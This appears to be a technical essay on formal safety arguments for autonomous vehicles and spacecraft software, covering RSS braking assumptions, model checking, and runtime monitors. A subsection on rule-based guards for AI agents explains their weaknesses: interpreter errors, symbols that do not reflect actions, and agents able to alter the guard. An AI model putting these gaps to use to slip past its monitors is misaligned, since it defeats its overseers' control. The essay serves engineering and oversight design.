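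Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below *d*, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". For up to *ρ* seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that it must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Similar formulas cover sideways distances, oncoming traffic and junctions.

Suppose that both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it brakes and about 120 metres while braking. The front car stops in about 56 metres, so the safe gap is about 79 metres. Mobileye compares the formula with the two-second rule taught to human drivers, which would give 60 metres at this speed. With these values, then, RSS is the more cautious of the two. Changing only the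 braking rates gives quite different answers:

| Situation | Rear braking (m/s²) | Front braking (m/s²) | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 8 | 79 m |
| Front car has better brakes than assumed | 4 | 10 | 90 m |
| Both cars on a 10% downhill slope | 3 | 7 | 111 m |
| Rear car has worn brakes | 3 | 8 | 119 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 4 | unlimited | 135 m |

If a car keeps the 79-metre gap but its worn brakes can manage only 3 m/s², it hits the stopped car in front at about 56 km/h. If its brakes are sound but the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the impact is at about 34 km/h. In both cases the software has applied the formula correctly to the numbers it was given.

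### What the inductive proof establishes

The proof that a car obeying these rules never hits the car in front is by induction. It shows that the first stretch of a journey is safe and that each safe stretch leads to another. The rules forbid a stationary car to set off in a dangerous situation, so the journey starts safely. Before the cars can collide, the gap must shrink to *d*. At that moment the rear car still has just enough room for the worst braking the model allows, and it begins its proper response. It therefore cannot hit the front car before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument then applies to each later stretch.

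The argument treats cars in pairs, so a self-driving car can work out its proper response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit. This keeps the computation small, but it depends on carefully chosen definitions. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

For a single lane, the theorem has this form:

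the front car never reverses or brakes harder than *B*, and the rear car responds properly ⇒ the rear car never hits the front car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. Their most general result is that if everybody follows the RSS rules, nobody collides. They call this "utopia", and it is a useful check that the rules do not contradict each other. It does not apply to roads where most drivers are human and do not know the RSS rules.

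For real traffic, the claim is that a self-driving car will never *cause* an accident. In RSS, causing an accident means being responsible for it, and a road user is responsible if it failed to make the proper response. A car that always responds properly is therefore by definition never responsible, even if it crashes. The theorem's substantial contribution is to show that when all the road users can see each other, at least one party to any collision must have broken the rules. But it doesn't establish how likely a crash is, which is mostly what a passenger wants to know.

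An example in the paper shows how a car can obey the RSS rules and still crash. The car is following another along a motorway at a safe distance by the formula. A third car is stationary ahead of them, out of the second driver's sight. The first car swerves around it at the last moment, but the following car may hit it if traffic alongside leaves no room to swerve. RSS had allowed the following car to assume that the car in front was keeping a proper distance from whatever lay ahead. The following car obeyed the rules and the car that broke them was not in the collision, so the researchers acknowledge that nobody is clearly responsible. They considered requiring cars to allow for a hidden stationary vehicle, but judged this incompatible with normal motorway driving. At 30 m/s, even with very strong braking of 10 m/s², every car would have to stay at least 45 metres behind the one in front.

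### "Software that never causes accidents"

Mobileye's public descriptions of RSS have mostly left out these conditions. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Amnon Shashua (2017), the company's chief executive and one of the paper's three authors, argued that a useful model must make it possible to write "software that never causes accidents" while traffic keeps flowing. He also stated that machines "always know their reaction time and braking power". The formula requires this, but a computer's information about its brakes comes only from its sensors and settings, and in the worked example an error of 1 m/s² was enough to cause a serious crash.

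The article also reported that Mobileye had compared RSS with a US government classification of six million crashes, and that all 37 crash types, covering 99.4 per cent of the total, fitted the model. The comparison tested whether RSS assigns blame as people would, which matters for a model of reasonable care, but it did not measure how many of the crashes an RSS-equipped car would have avoided.

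Mobileye's fact sheet *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)* argues that because RSS "can be proved correct", testing is needed only to ensure that the implementation matches the specification. Such testing would not measure whether real brakes, road surfaces and drivers stay within the limits that the proof assumes.

Mobileye's boldest wording is on its safety methodology page, where it writes that following RSS "guarantees that accidents will never be caused by the AV [autonomous vehicle] agent" and gives the goal for driving decisions as "zero events". Mobileye treats perception failures separately on that page and expects some to happen. But few readers will realise that "caused" has a special definition, under which a car that follows the RSS rules cannot cause an accident.

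Weast (2020), writing at Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, states the claim more fully, saying that there should be no accidents when nothing else on the vehicle fails, the car perceives everyone accurately, and other road users behave within the assumed bounds. This is close to what the mathematics supports. In the next sentence, however, Weast concludes that only sensing failures could lead to an accident. That follows only because Weast has just assumed away brake failures and unreasonable drivers, yet the paper then estimates the safety of the whole car from the reliability of its sensors.

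### Friction, hills and a missing case

The most detailed examination of the formula came from a project that Intel funded. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirmed the equation for common situations and then examined what a car would need to know to use it. Mainly, it would need to know the true braking ability of both cars over the next few seconds, which depends on many things that neither car can measure well.

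Friction between tyres and road limits how hard a car can brake. A slope reduces the force pressing the tyres onto the road, and on the way down gravity also works against the brakes. On a 10 per cent slope, gravity reduces deceleration by about 1 m/s², which is why the downhill gap in the table is 32 metres longer even though both cars lose the same amount. In a curve, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car and have less left for stopping it. Brakes weaken when they overheat or when a puddle splashes them. The front car may have better tyres than its maker fitted. Grip also depends on the strip of road under each tyre, so average road conditions are of little help. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

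Some events break the assumptions. A boulder falling onto the road, for example, can stop the front car faster than any brakes could. In one hypothetical case, two cars drive down into an icy valley with a large gap between them. The front car slides up the other side, then slides back down and hits the rear car, which has slid to the bottom. Sensor readings add another uncertainty. There is always some chance that a run of bad measurements will mislead the car, and it may not have time to take enough readings to make that chance negligible. Koopman and colleagues concluded that this kind of uncertainty limits what anyone can formally prove about a real vehicle.

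They also found a gap in the mathematics. The formula compares the places where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving. Suppose that both cars travel at 30 m/s and that the rear one has much better brakes, with *b* = 8 and *B* = 4. The response time is one second, and the rear car does not accelerate. Then

*d* = 30 + 56.25 − 112.5 = −26.25,

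which the formula turns into a safe gap of zero. Yet in the first second the front car slows to 26 m/s while the rear one continues at 30, so the gap shrinks by 2 metres. The rear car then brakes harder, but it needs another second to match the front car's speed and gains 2 more metres in that time. It needs a gap of 4 metres. In the formula's arithmetic, the rear car passes through the front one and stops safely behind it.

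The original proof is valid because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. But this assumption appears midway through the proof, not in the statement of the result, where a programmer would look for it. The omission matters little while a manufacturer sets *B* high enough to cover almost any car on the road, but it would matter if a car with excellent brakes estimated the braking of the lorry ahead and used that lower figure to follow more closely. Koopman and colleagues added an equation for such cases. They found the problem while modelling the formula with simulation software, a good example of an easy check correcting the use of a valid proof.

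A proof assistant would probably have exposed the missing condition earlier, because it accepts a theorem only when the statement includes all the conditions the proof needs. A year before RSS appeared, Albert Rizaldi and colleagues in Munich published a checker for safe following distances with a proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Their derivation began by listing every possible relative position of the two cars' stopping points.

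In 2022 Ichiro Hasuo and colleagues in Japan gave RSS a more formal foundation, with a logic for deriving its rules step by step. They also introduced "goal-aware RSS", whose rules are meant to guarantee that the car reaches a goal, such as stopping at a chosen place on the hard shoulder after changing lanes, as well as avoiding collisions. This property is closer to what people want, since a car that stops in a live motorway lane may have obeyed the original rules while leaving its passengers in danger. The new theorems still take the limits on braking as given.

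### Narrower operating conditions

Assuming the worst everywhere could deal with this uncertainty, but it would require impractically long gaps between cars. Koopman and colleagues calculated that with both cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface, the safe gap is more than half a kilometre. Nobody would tolerate such a gap on a dry summer day, and other drivers would fill it.

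They proposed dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, called micro-ODDs. One might cover a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another a steep hill with patches of ice. For each region, engineers set bounds on friction, slope and braking, then prove what distance is safe under the worst combination of values within those bounds. The car switches between regions as conditions change. It might adopt the icy settings before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or slow down sharply when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. Outside every defined region, it falls back on defensive behaviour, such as stopping.

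The proof covers the car's behaviour inside a region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right region. Koopman and colleagues accept that this may look like shuffling the problem around, but they argue that the new question is easier to work on, because engineers can test each region's worst case on a track and combine weather reports, maps and sensor readings to make the choice. That seems right, provided that the safety case reports the error rate of the choice alongside the proof. If a car treats black ice as wet asphalt, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the road the car is on. The researchers left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work, so their proposal identifies what evidence is needed but doesn't provide it.

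### From a hundred thousand hours to one in a billion

RSS depends on accurate positions and speeds for the other cars, and sensors sometimes get these wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues nevertheless claimed that their complete design could reach a rate of 10⁻⁹ at-fault accidents per hour with the sensors validated on only about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving, one ten-thousandth of what the direct method requires.

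The saving comes from using three sensing subsystems built on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each classifies the situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority, as with SIFT's processors. The design can fail through a "miss", when it classifies a dangerous situation as safe, or a "ghost", when it brakes for a danger that is not there. Either failure requires at least two subsystems to make the same mistake at the same time.

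Let *p* be the highest probability that any one subsystem makes a given type of mistake. For each pair, the limit would be *p*² if the subsystems were independent, and the paper allows for some dependence by raising it to *cp*². There are three pairs and two types of mistake, which gives

probability of a dangerous error ≤ 6*cp*².

With *p* = 10⁻⁵ per hour and *c* = 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the target. About 10⁵ hours of data are enough to estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so engineers can validate each subsystem separately.

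The calculation is correct, but its result depends almost entirely on *c*. If one in ten of the cameras' misses happens in conditions that also blind the lidar, the two miss together about once in a million hours. That is a thousand times more often than the target allows, and it makes *c* 10,000. The recorded driving would probably not reveal this, because at that rate there is about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure in 10⁵ hours. To measure *c* directly, the engineers would need roughly the amount of driving that the method was supposed to save.

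The paper gives engineering reasons for expecting *c* to be small. Metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to confuse a camera, while bad weather affects the camera and leaves radar working. In fog, heavy rain and snow, the camera tends to miss objects, whereas the lidar may mistake reflections from particles in the air for objects. In thick fog the affected subsystems would also make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do less harm. These are sensible reasons for choosing the design, but they do not establish a value for *c*, and they concern only the physics of the sensors. Subsystems that fail for different physical reasons can still share a map, a power supply or a labelling mistake in the data used to test them.

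Weast presented a version with two channels, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10⁸ hours. Weast describes this as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by the paper's own figure of one injury accident in 50,000 hours, the ratio is 2,000. With only two channels, there is no majority to settle a disagreement. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer real obstacles but brakes more often for ghosts, which are obstacles that aren't there. Weast considers ghosts harmless as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but also observes that human drivers often follow too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had counted ghosts as safety errors because a car that brakes hard at speed for no reason may be hit from behind.

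Mobileye has continued to rely on the argument. Its methodology page gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, and its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* claims that validation will take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. Mobileye is more careful in a set of slides for investors, where it adds the condition that "the errors are independent". A reviewer should ask for the evidence behind that condition first, since *c* can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

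### Assumptions that a regulator can inspect

Much of this criticism is possible only because RSS states its assumptions openly. Every driver guesses how hard the car in front might brake. A human driver could not give the number, and nobody can easily read it off a neural network trained to drive, but in RSS it is a parameter called *B*. A regulator can look up its value, ask how often real cars brake harder, and demand a different value for wet roads. After a crash, investigators can compare what the other car did with what the software assumed.

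Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". Raising *B* makes this less likely but makes the car drive more cautiously, and at the extreme it must treat every vehicle ahead as a stationary object. They argued that regulators should set the values because the choice balances risk against traffic flow for everyone. Weast adds that acceptable values may differ between countries. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Unwritten Rules of the Road* invites outsiders to look for situations that RSS cannot handle, and Mobileye's parent company at the time funded a study that found some.

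This is a good defence of RSS as a language for stating what a car assumes, but it does not show that any particular values are right. If one car in a thousand can brake harder than *B*, we cannot tell from the proof how many collisions will follow, and a safety case needs that number.

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering body IEEE in 2022, lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model for automated driving. It does not require them to use RSS. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not cover perception or prediction errors and "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". A companion document, IEEE 3321, advises developers on how to find and validate values for the assumptions, and it carries a similar disclaimer, which few companies include when they describe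 their own safety models.

The group is still working on IEEE 2846. In May 2026 it released the approved text of an amendment that, according to IEEE, adds lane-change situations and more types of road user. A status report from the same month (IEEE, 2026) names eight active voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and NVIDIA. Mobileye is not among them, although it lists IEEE 2846 as one of the standards efforts connected with RSS. The practice of declaring assumptions has evidently spread beyond Mobileye, which promoted it. A manufacturer can now truthfully say that its car follows IEEE 2846, and a reader who has not seen the scope statement may take that as a guarantee about the car.

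### Mobileye and NVIDIA since 2019

NVIDIA announced a rival model called Safety Force Field in 2019. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) called it a close replica of RSS and matched the two term by term, with "unsafe situation" for "dangerous situation" and "safety procedure" for "proper response". Mobileye was not a neutral judge, but one of its objections is technically important. It found only one simple example of the safety procedure in NVIDIA's paper and no full definition, and without a definition, a proof that the procedure avoids collisions is of little use to a reviewer.

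NVIDIA's more recent claims are broader and less mathematical. In 2025 it launched Halos, which it calls "a comprehensive safety system", covering chips, software, tools and services. A 2026 announcement carried by Self Driving Cars 360 describes an evaluation framework for building "a credible safety case", drawing on more than 330 research papers and 1,000 patents. Tools and guidelines may well help engineers write a better safety case. But the number of papers and patents is evidence of effort, and a reviewer still has to ask which property of which vehicle any of them supports.

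Mobileye has moved towards a more modest standard. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires that the whole system go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and that it pose no unreasonable risk, with the company stating openly what it considers unreasonable. The first requirement is far weaker than the thousandfold improvement of 2017, but a large fleet could realistically demonstrate it. The second keeps the most valuable part of RSS, its public statement of what counts as reasonable.

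Mobileye's wording had also changed by June 2026. Its *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026) accurately calls RSS "a formally defined model" that gives industry and regulators a common language. The post pairs RSS with Primary-Guardian-Fallback, a design for decisions that a yes-or-no vote among three sensors can't settle, such as where the lane runs. The primary system proposes an answer, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the fallback takes over if it is not. The post says that the guardian validates "every driving decision". This describes the guardian's purpose, but a safety case would also need to report how often the guardian approves a bad decision.

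Headlines can still overstate the evidence. In May 2026 Mobileye announced that TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, "certifies" its approach to safety for driverless vehicles. According to the text of the announcement, the auditors spent a year reviewing the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities, then issued a formal recommendation that its safety management system met European Union requirements (Mobileye, 2026). Such an audit is useful evidence about how the company works, but it does not test the braking assumptions in RSS or the independence of the sensors. Both already matter on public roads. In September 2026 Mobileye (2026) reported that its driving system was in more than 60 per cent of the vehicles with valid German permits for testing at Level 4, where a car drives itself within set conditions without relying on a human to take over.

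## State-machine models and the machines they describe

RSS describes traffic with equations for speed and distance. Other parts of an autonomous vehicle's software choose among a few modes, such as waiting, changing lane or obeying a stop command, and engineers often design these parts as automata. Automata theory provides the exhaustive search used in model checking, as well as methods for building controllers from specifications and monitors that stop a program before it breaks a rule. All these methods work on the automaton as written, and the real machine may behave differently.

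### How a model checker finds a bad run

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how SPIN, the model checker they used on spacecraft software, performs its search. The engineer describes each part of the program as a finite automaton. SPIN combines the parts into one large automaton, whose runs include every order in which the parts could take their steps. It then negates the property being checked and turns the result into a second automaton, which accepts exactly the runs that break the property. Finally, it runs the two automata side by side. Any run they share is a counterexample, and if they share none, the model has the property.

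The three-state braking controller is small enough to check by hand. For simplicity, this check omits the 0.2-second deadline and requires only that braking eventually follows any report of an obstacle. The negation is that at some moment an obstacle is reported and the car does not brake then or later. A watcher with two states can recognise such runs. It starts in Idle and may move to Waiting at any tick when an obstacle is reported and the controller is not braking. It stays in Waiting as long as the controller does not brake, and has no legal move from there once the controller reaches Brake. A run breaks the property if the watcher can stay in Waiting forever.

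The faulty draft of the controller gave up whenever the report vanished. With a flickering report, it produces this sequence of pairs:

(Cruise, Idle) → (Prepare, Waiting) → (Cruise, Waiting) → (Prepare, Waiting) → …

The second and fourth pairs are the same, so the run can repeat forever, and the checker has its counterexample. In the corrected design, Prepare always leads to Brake:

(Cruise, Idle) → (Prepare, Waiting) → (Brake, Waiting) → no legal move.

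Three controller states and two watcher states make only six pairs. Any endless run must return to a pair it has already visited, so the checker only has to look for loops. The corrected design can reach five of the six pairs, and none of the loops among them has the watcher in Waiting, so the property holds. Real models can have millions of combined states, but the reasoning is the same.

### Controllers "based on automata theory"

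A safety case that describes a product only as "based on automata theory" omits the useful details of which model was checked, for which property, and with what result.

The driving software for Alice, a driverless vehicle built at the California Institute of Technology, included a state machine with five states, among them Paused and Running. One required property was that a pause command from DARPA, the US defence research agency, would eventually put the vehicle into Paused unless it was disabled. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), model checking with SPIN showed that an early implementation did not satisfy its required properties. Being "based on automata theory" did not make that implementation correct.

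Engineers can also use the theory to construct a controller instead of checking one. In supervisory control theory, they supply one automaton for everything the system could do and another for what it is allowed to do. An algorithm then computes a supervisor, which disables events that would lead to a violation. In *Modeling and Synthesis of the Lane Change Function of an Autonomous Vehicle*, Krook, Zita and colleagues obtained supervisors that were "correct by construction", but they could not easily tell which functions the supervisors had disabled until they expressed the supervisor as conditions on individual events. This difficulty matters because a supervisor can obey a rule about lane changes by forbidding useful ones. The supervisors also restricted how the input data could change, so the guarantee depended on the behaviour of other modules that supplied the data.

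### The Remote Agent before its flight

The Remote Agent was artificial intelligence software that planned a spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. NASA's Ames Research Center developed it with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and in May 1999 it controlled Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched to test new technology. Two years earlier, a group at Ames had used SPIN on part of the Executive, the component that carried out the plans.

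The group modelled how the Executive prevented conflicts between tasks. One task might need a camera on while another needed it off, so each task had to lock a condition before bringing it about. A background process called the daemon ran whenever something changed and checked that the spacecraft still matched the table of locks. The group spent about twelve person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of program to a 500-line model. Checking the model took one more week, and a typical search finished within 20 seconds.

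Researchers checked two properties of the Remote Agent. A task should release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it should be stopped. The attempt exposed five errors, one of which was only a harmless inefficiency. The Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

One of the errors was in the daemon. Before going to sleep, it compared a counter of events with the value it had last recorded. If the numbers matched, nothing new had happened, and it slept until the next event. But if an event arrived between the comparison and the sleep, the daemon would stay asleep and fail to detect the fault it was supposed to catch. The group suggested putting the comparison and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

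The group had simplified the program informally and had not proved that the model kept all of the program's errors. This mattered little for finding bugs, since every error in the model turned out to be in the program too. But finding no errors in the model would not have shown that the program had none.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. It had achieved 70 per cent of its objectives by 7 a.m. the next day, when engineers noticed that it had not executed a command as expected. The Executive was deadlocked because two of its tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could supply.

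The spacecraft was otherwise healthy, and the designers had made sure that a single command could switch the Remote Agent off. The team interrupted the experiment, found the cause by late afternoon, and completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run that Friday. They also wrote a fix, but the mission decided not to send it because it had been through little testing and the problem was very unlikely to recur.

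Havelund and colleagues call the error "exactly isomorphic" to the one in the daemon. In both places, the program compared an event counter and then waited, without a critical section around the two steps, so an event that arrived between them was lost. The consequences differed only because of the code's context. The daemon would have overlooked a fault, whereas in flight the task that should have sent the next event was waiting for the task that had just gone to sleep.

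The 1997 check missed the flight error because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The Ames group had been evaluating the technology and had neither the task nor the resources to validate the whole Remote Agent. For its formal approval, the software went through more conventional testing, and over 300 hours of system-level tests did not trigger the deadlock. Before launch, a claim that NASA had model-checked part of the Executive would have been true, but it would not have been evidence about the part that failed.

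After the failure, the Ames group tried to find the error over a weekend without talking to the team that had already diagnosed it. Some members read the program and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others modelled the key part in Java, and on Sunday morning a new tool called Java PathFinder, which translated the model for SPIN, reported the deadlock. This is weaker evidence for automatic checking than it may seem, because the group already knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and people on both sides recognised the pattern from 1997. The model checker turned their suspicion into a specific run that ended in deadlock. Tests rarely produce such a run because they do not control the order in which tasks take turns.

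### A lane change to the wrong side

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had a similar experience with software under development for a self-driving car. The first of their studies, Zita's *Application of formal verification to the lane change module*, describes how they modelled the module by hand as an automaton with variables and found errors in the model. They then wrote tests to trigger the same behaviour in the actual program, and it misbehaved in the same way. The tests matter because the modeller may have introduced an error that is not in the program.

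*Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) continued the work with the company Zenuity. It examined the component that tracks a lane change from request to completion. The earlier study had found that in some circumstances the car could signal right, check the traffic on the right, and then move left. The new study checked a stricter rule, that the car may change lanes only to the side it has indicated.

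The researchers translated the MATLAB program by hand into an automaton. They wrote the rule as a second automaton that gets stuck if a lane change finishes on the wrong side, and used a tool called Supremica to check whether the combined system could get stuck. The model of the program had only 76 locations, but with its 20 variables and the rule included, the combined system had 1,522,117 reachable states. Supremica searched them in less than a second and returned a counterexample 43 events long. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) reports that the behaviour was traced to a bug in the program through reviews and simulation.

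A proof that a repaired version obeys the rule would not cover most of what makes a lane change safe. The rule concerns only the indicated side, so a car can obey it by signalling left and moving left into another vehicle. The researchers had also replaced continuously changing quantities with simple decision variables, because a more detailed model would probably have had too many states to search. A theorem about such a model assumes that other software has made these decisions correctly. Deciding what to leave out of a model takes care, and Luckcuck compares the skill to that of designing good tests.

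### Learning the model from the program

Translating a program by hand is slow, and the translator can make mistakes. An algorithm can instead build the automaton by running the program and observing its behavior. *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software* (2022) describes an attempt to do this for the same lane-change component.

The L\* algorithm uses two types of query. The first tests whether the program can carry out a particular sequence of events, and the algorithm records the answers in a table. When the table suggests a complete automaton, the second tests whether any sequence distinguishes that automaton from the program. If one does, the algorithm adds it to the table and continues.

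The component relied on ten calls to other software, which the researchers replaced with ten yes-or-no inputs. Together with a lane-change request that has three possible values, this gave

3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072

possible events. The researchers could rule out half of them, but L\* still ran out of memory. In the longest attempt it had asked about half a million questions after 13 hours and found only eight states. It succeeded after the researchers studied the program's logic and cut the list to twelve events by hand. A second algorithm, which could look at the program's variables, learned a model with 37 states in 68 seconds.

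A bug known to be in the program also appeared in the learned model. This is encouraging, because checking a model can reveal a bug only if the model contains it. But the researchers compared the model with the program by simulating selected runs, which they acknowledged was not exhaustive, and they did not formally verify the learned model. Selvaraj adds that the simplifications needed for learning made it hard to express the rule about the indicated side, which was the most relevant safety rule. Automatic learning had reduced the risk of translation errors, but people still had to judge what to leave out.

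### Monitors that watch and halt

If engineers cannot check a program in advance, they can run a monitor beside it. Before each step, the program sends the monitor a symbol describing what it is about to do. If the monitor's automaton has a transition for that symbol from its current state, the step goes ahead; otherwise, the monitor stops the program.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* worked out the limits of such monitors. A monitor sees the steps so far but cannot see the future or the other runs that might have happened. It can therefore enforce a rule only if each run satisfies or breaks the rule by itself, every violation shows up after finitely many steps, and no later step can undo it. These conditions define what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Here "bad" means whatever the rule forbids, which may have little to do with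 physical safety.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton needs only two states:

| State | File read | Message sent | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | moves to "file read" | allowed | allowed |
| File read | allowed | program stopped | allowed |

A monitor cannot enforce a promise that something good will eventually happen. Schneider considers a shop that should provide a service after a customer pays. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else before it provides the service, but the shop can still do nothing, and stopping it then does not get the customer the service.

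Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties, such as the braking controller's deadline. A monitor can detect a violation once 0.2 seconds have passed without braking, but if it can only halt the software, it can't stop time from passing or apply the brakes. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that limits how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. If the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by preventing further steps.

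Later researchers proved that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce more than safety properties. Vehicles need this ability because a car may still be travelling at 100 km/h after its software stops.

### Rules for AI agents

Developers now put rule-based guards around AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Suppose that a company lets an agent read customer records and answer email. It could place Schneider's two-state automaton between the agent and its tools. If the guard works correctly, it guarantees that

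no "message sent" symbol follows a "file read" symbol in any run that the guard allows.

The guarantee holds whatever the language model has learned and however it interprets its instructions. This is an advantage over asking the model to follow the rule, because the model may misunderstand or ignore the request. But the theorem is about symbols, and it applies to the agent only if those symbols correspond to what the agent does. As Schneider points out, the automaton captures the intended rule only if a program can never send a message without producing the corresponding symbol. The guard must also control the agent well enough to stop it, and the agent must be unable to alter the guard.

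For an agent with a short list of tools, each with one fixed function, engineers can check the connection between the model and the agent tool by tool. An agent that writes its own programs or operates a web browser has no such list. Its guard needs another component to interpret each action, and that component may be a trained model that makes mistakes. If it recognises 99 per cent of messages and the agent tries to send 1,000 forbidden ones, about ten will get through even though the automaton is correct. A safety case should therefore report the interpreter's measured error rate beside any proof about the automaton, and say which agent and tools the measurement covered. A product that translates the rules from ordinary language into logic adds another step that needs its own evidence.

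The company wants no customer data to leak, but Schneider's result shows that a monitor watching the agent cannot enforce exactly that. Whether a message reveals something about a record depends on what the agent would have written if the record had been different, which a single run does not show. The guard can only enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on all messages after reading a file, which would also stop the agent from answering a customer whose record it had just read. A more permissive rule would make the agent more useful but require a finer interpretation of each message. A guard that only halts the agent also cannot ensure that the agent ever answers the email.

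### Checking that the model still fits

Finite automata represent speed and distance poorly, so researchers also use hybrid programs, which combine a controller's decisions with equations of motion. These models allow more realistic proofs but also new mistakes. A hybrid program often expresses an assumption as a test, and the analysis discards any run that fails it. Assumptions that are too strong may discard every run in which the controller would have had to act. Selvaraj describes a faulty controller that never brakes, in a model whose obstacles always move out of its way. A theorem prover could correctly conclude that this controller never hits anything. Selvaraj and three colleagues proved conditions that exclude this error and a related one. These conditions help to make the model sensible, but they do not ensure that it describes real roads accurately.

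ModelPlex, a method for generating monitors from proved models, is the best reply so far to this gap between model and machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies it to RSS. The researchers first used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the RSS distance rules do not collide, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. The theorem has the form

*A* → [*α*]*P*.

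The theorem states that if the conditions *A* hold at the start, then *P*, the absence of a collision, is true after every possible run of the hybrid program *α*. While the car drives, the monitor takes two successive sets of measurements and checks whether *α* could have led from the first to the second. If it could, and the first set satisfied *A*, the theorem applies to the second. The theorem prover reduces this question to arithmetic in advance, so the car only has to insert the measured numbers.

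In the motorway example from RSS, the model assumed the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the car's speed falls from 30 to 29 m/s in a tenth of a second, it is braking at 10 m/s², which exceeds that limit, so the monitor raises an alarm. The same method would quickly expose the model with the helpful obstacles, because a real obstacle that stayed where it was would not match it.

The monitor raises an alarm only after reality has departed from the model. By then, the rear car in the example has already left too small a gap and may hit the car in front. A useful system needs a fallback with its own evidence, because the original theorem no longer applies. A monitor is most helpful when the mismatch appears early, for instance when weak braking during a gentle stop reveals a slippery road well before an emergency.

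Measurement errors make the check less precise. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the acceleration calculated over a tenth of a second can be wrong by 2 m/s². The monitor could then mistake ordinary braking for a violation or overlook a real one. Engineers can allow for such errors in the model, but they must then prove safety for a wider range of behaviour, which usually requires longer gaps between cars.

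The monitor can also compare only quantities that the model describes and the sensors measure. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the measurements may still fit the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* acknowledges this limit. It states that formal methods guarantee correctness "in a model of physics" and recommends simulation and testing to examine how faithful the model is. Its proofs do not yet cover lane changes, because it leaves sideways movement to future research.

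*Certified Control* (2021) offers a partial answer to the perception problem. It proposes that the main controller give the monitor a certificate with evidence that the controller's next action is safe. It argues that a conventional monitor, which interprets the surroundings itself, is not ideal for autonomous vehicles. The monitor only checks the certificate, so engineers can verify a much smaller piece of software than the whole driving system. The researchers tried this on a model race car that detects obstacles with lidar, and formally verified part of the design. The evidence still comes from sensors, so the safety case also needs measurements of how often those sensors make an occupied road look clear.

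## Proofs about one component: neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers can translate a lane-change program into an automaton because it is written as a set of rules. A trained neural network consists of learned numbers, so researchers have developed methods for reasoning about those numbers directly. They have tried many of these methods on the same example, a set of small networks that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. Most of the resulting proofs concern a single piece of advice. They do not show that a drone that keeps following the advice will avoid a collision, and it turned out that such a drone does not always avoid one.

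### ACAS Xu and its tables

ACAS X is a family of systems meant to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners carry today. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is for drones and can also advise turns, which are the subject of most of the research. About once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3 degrees a second.

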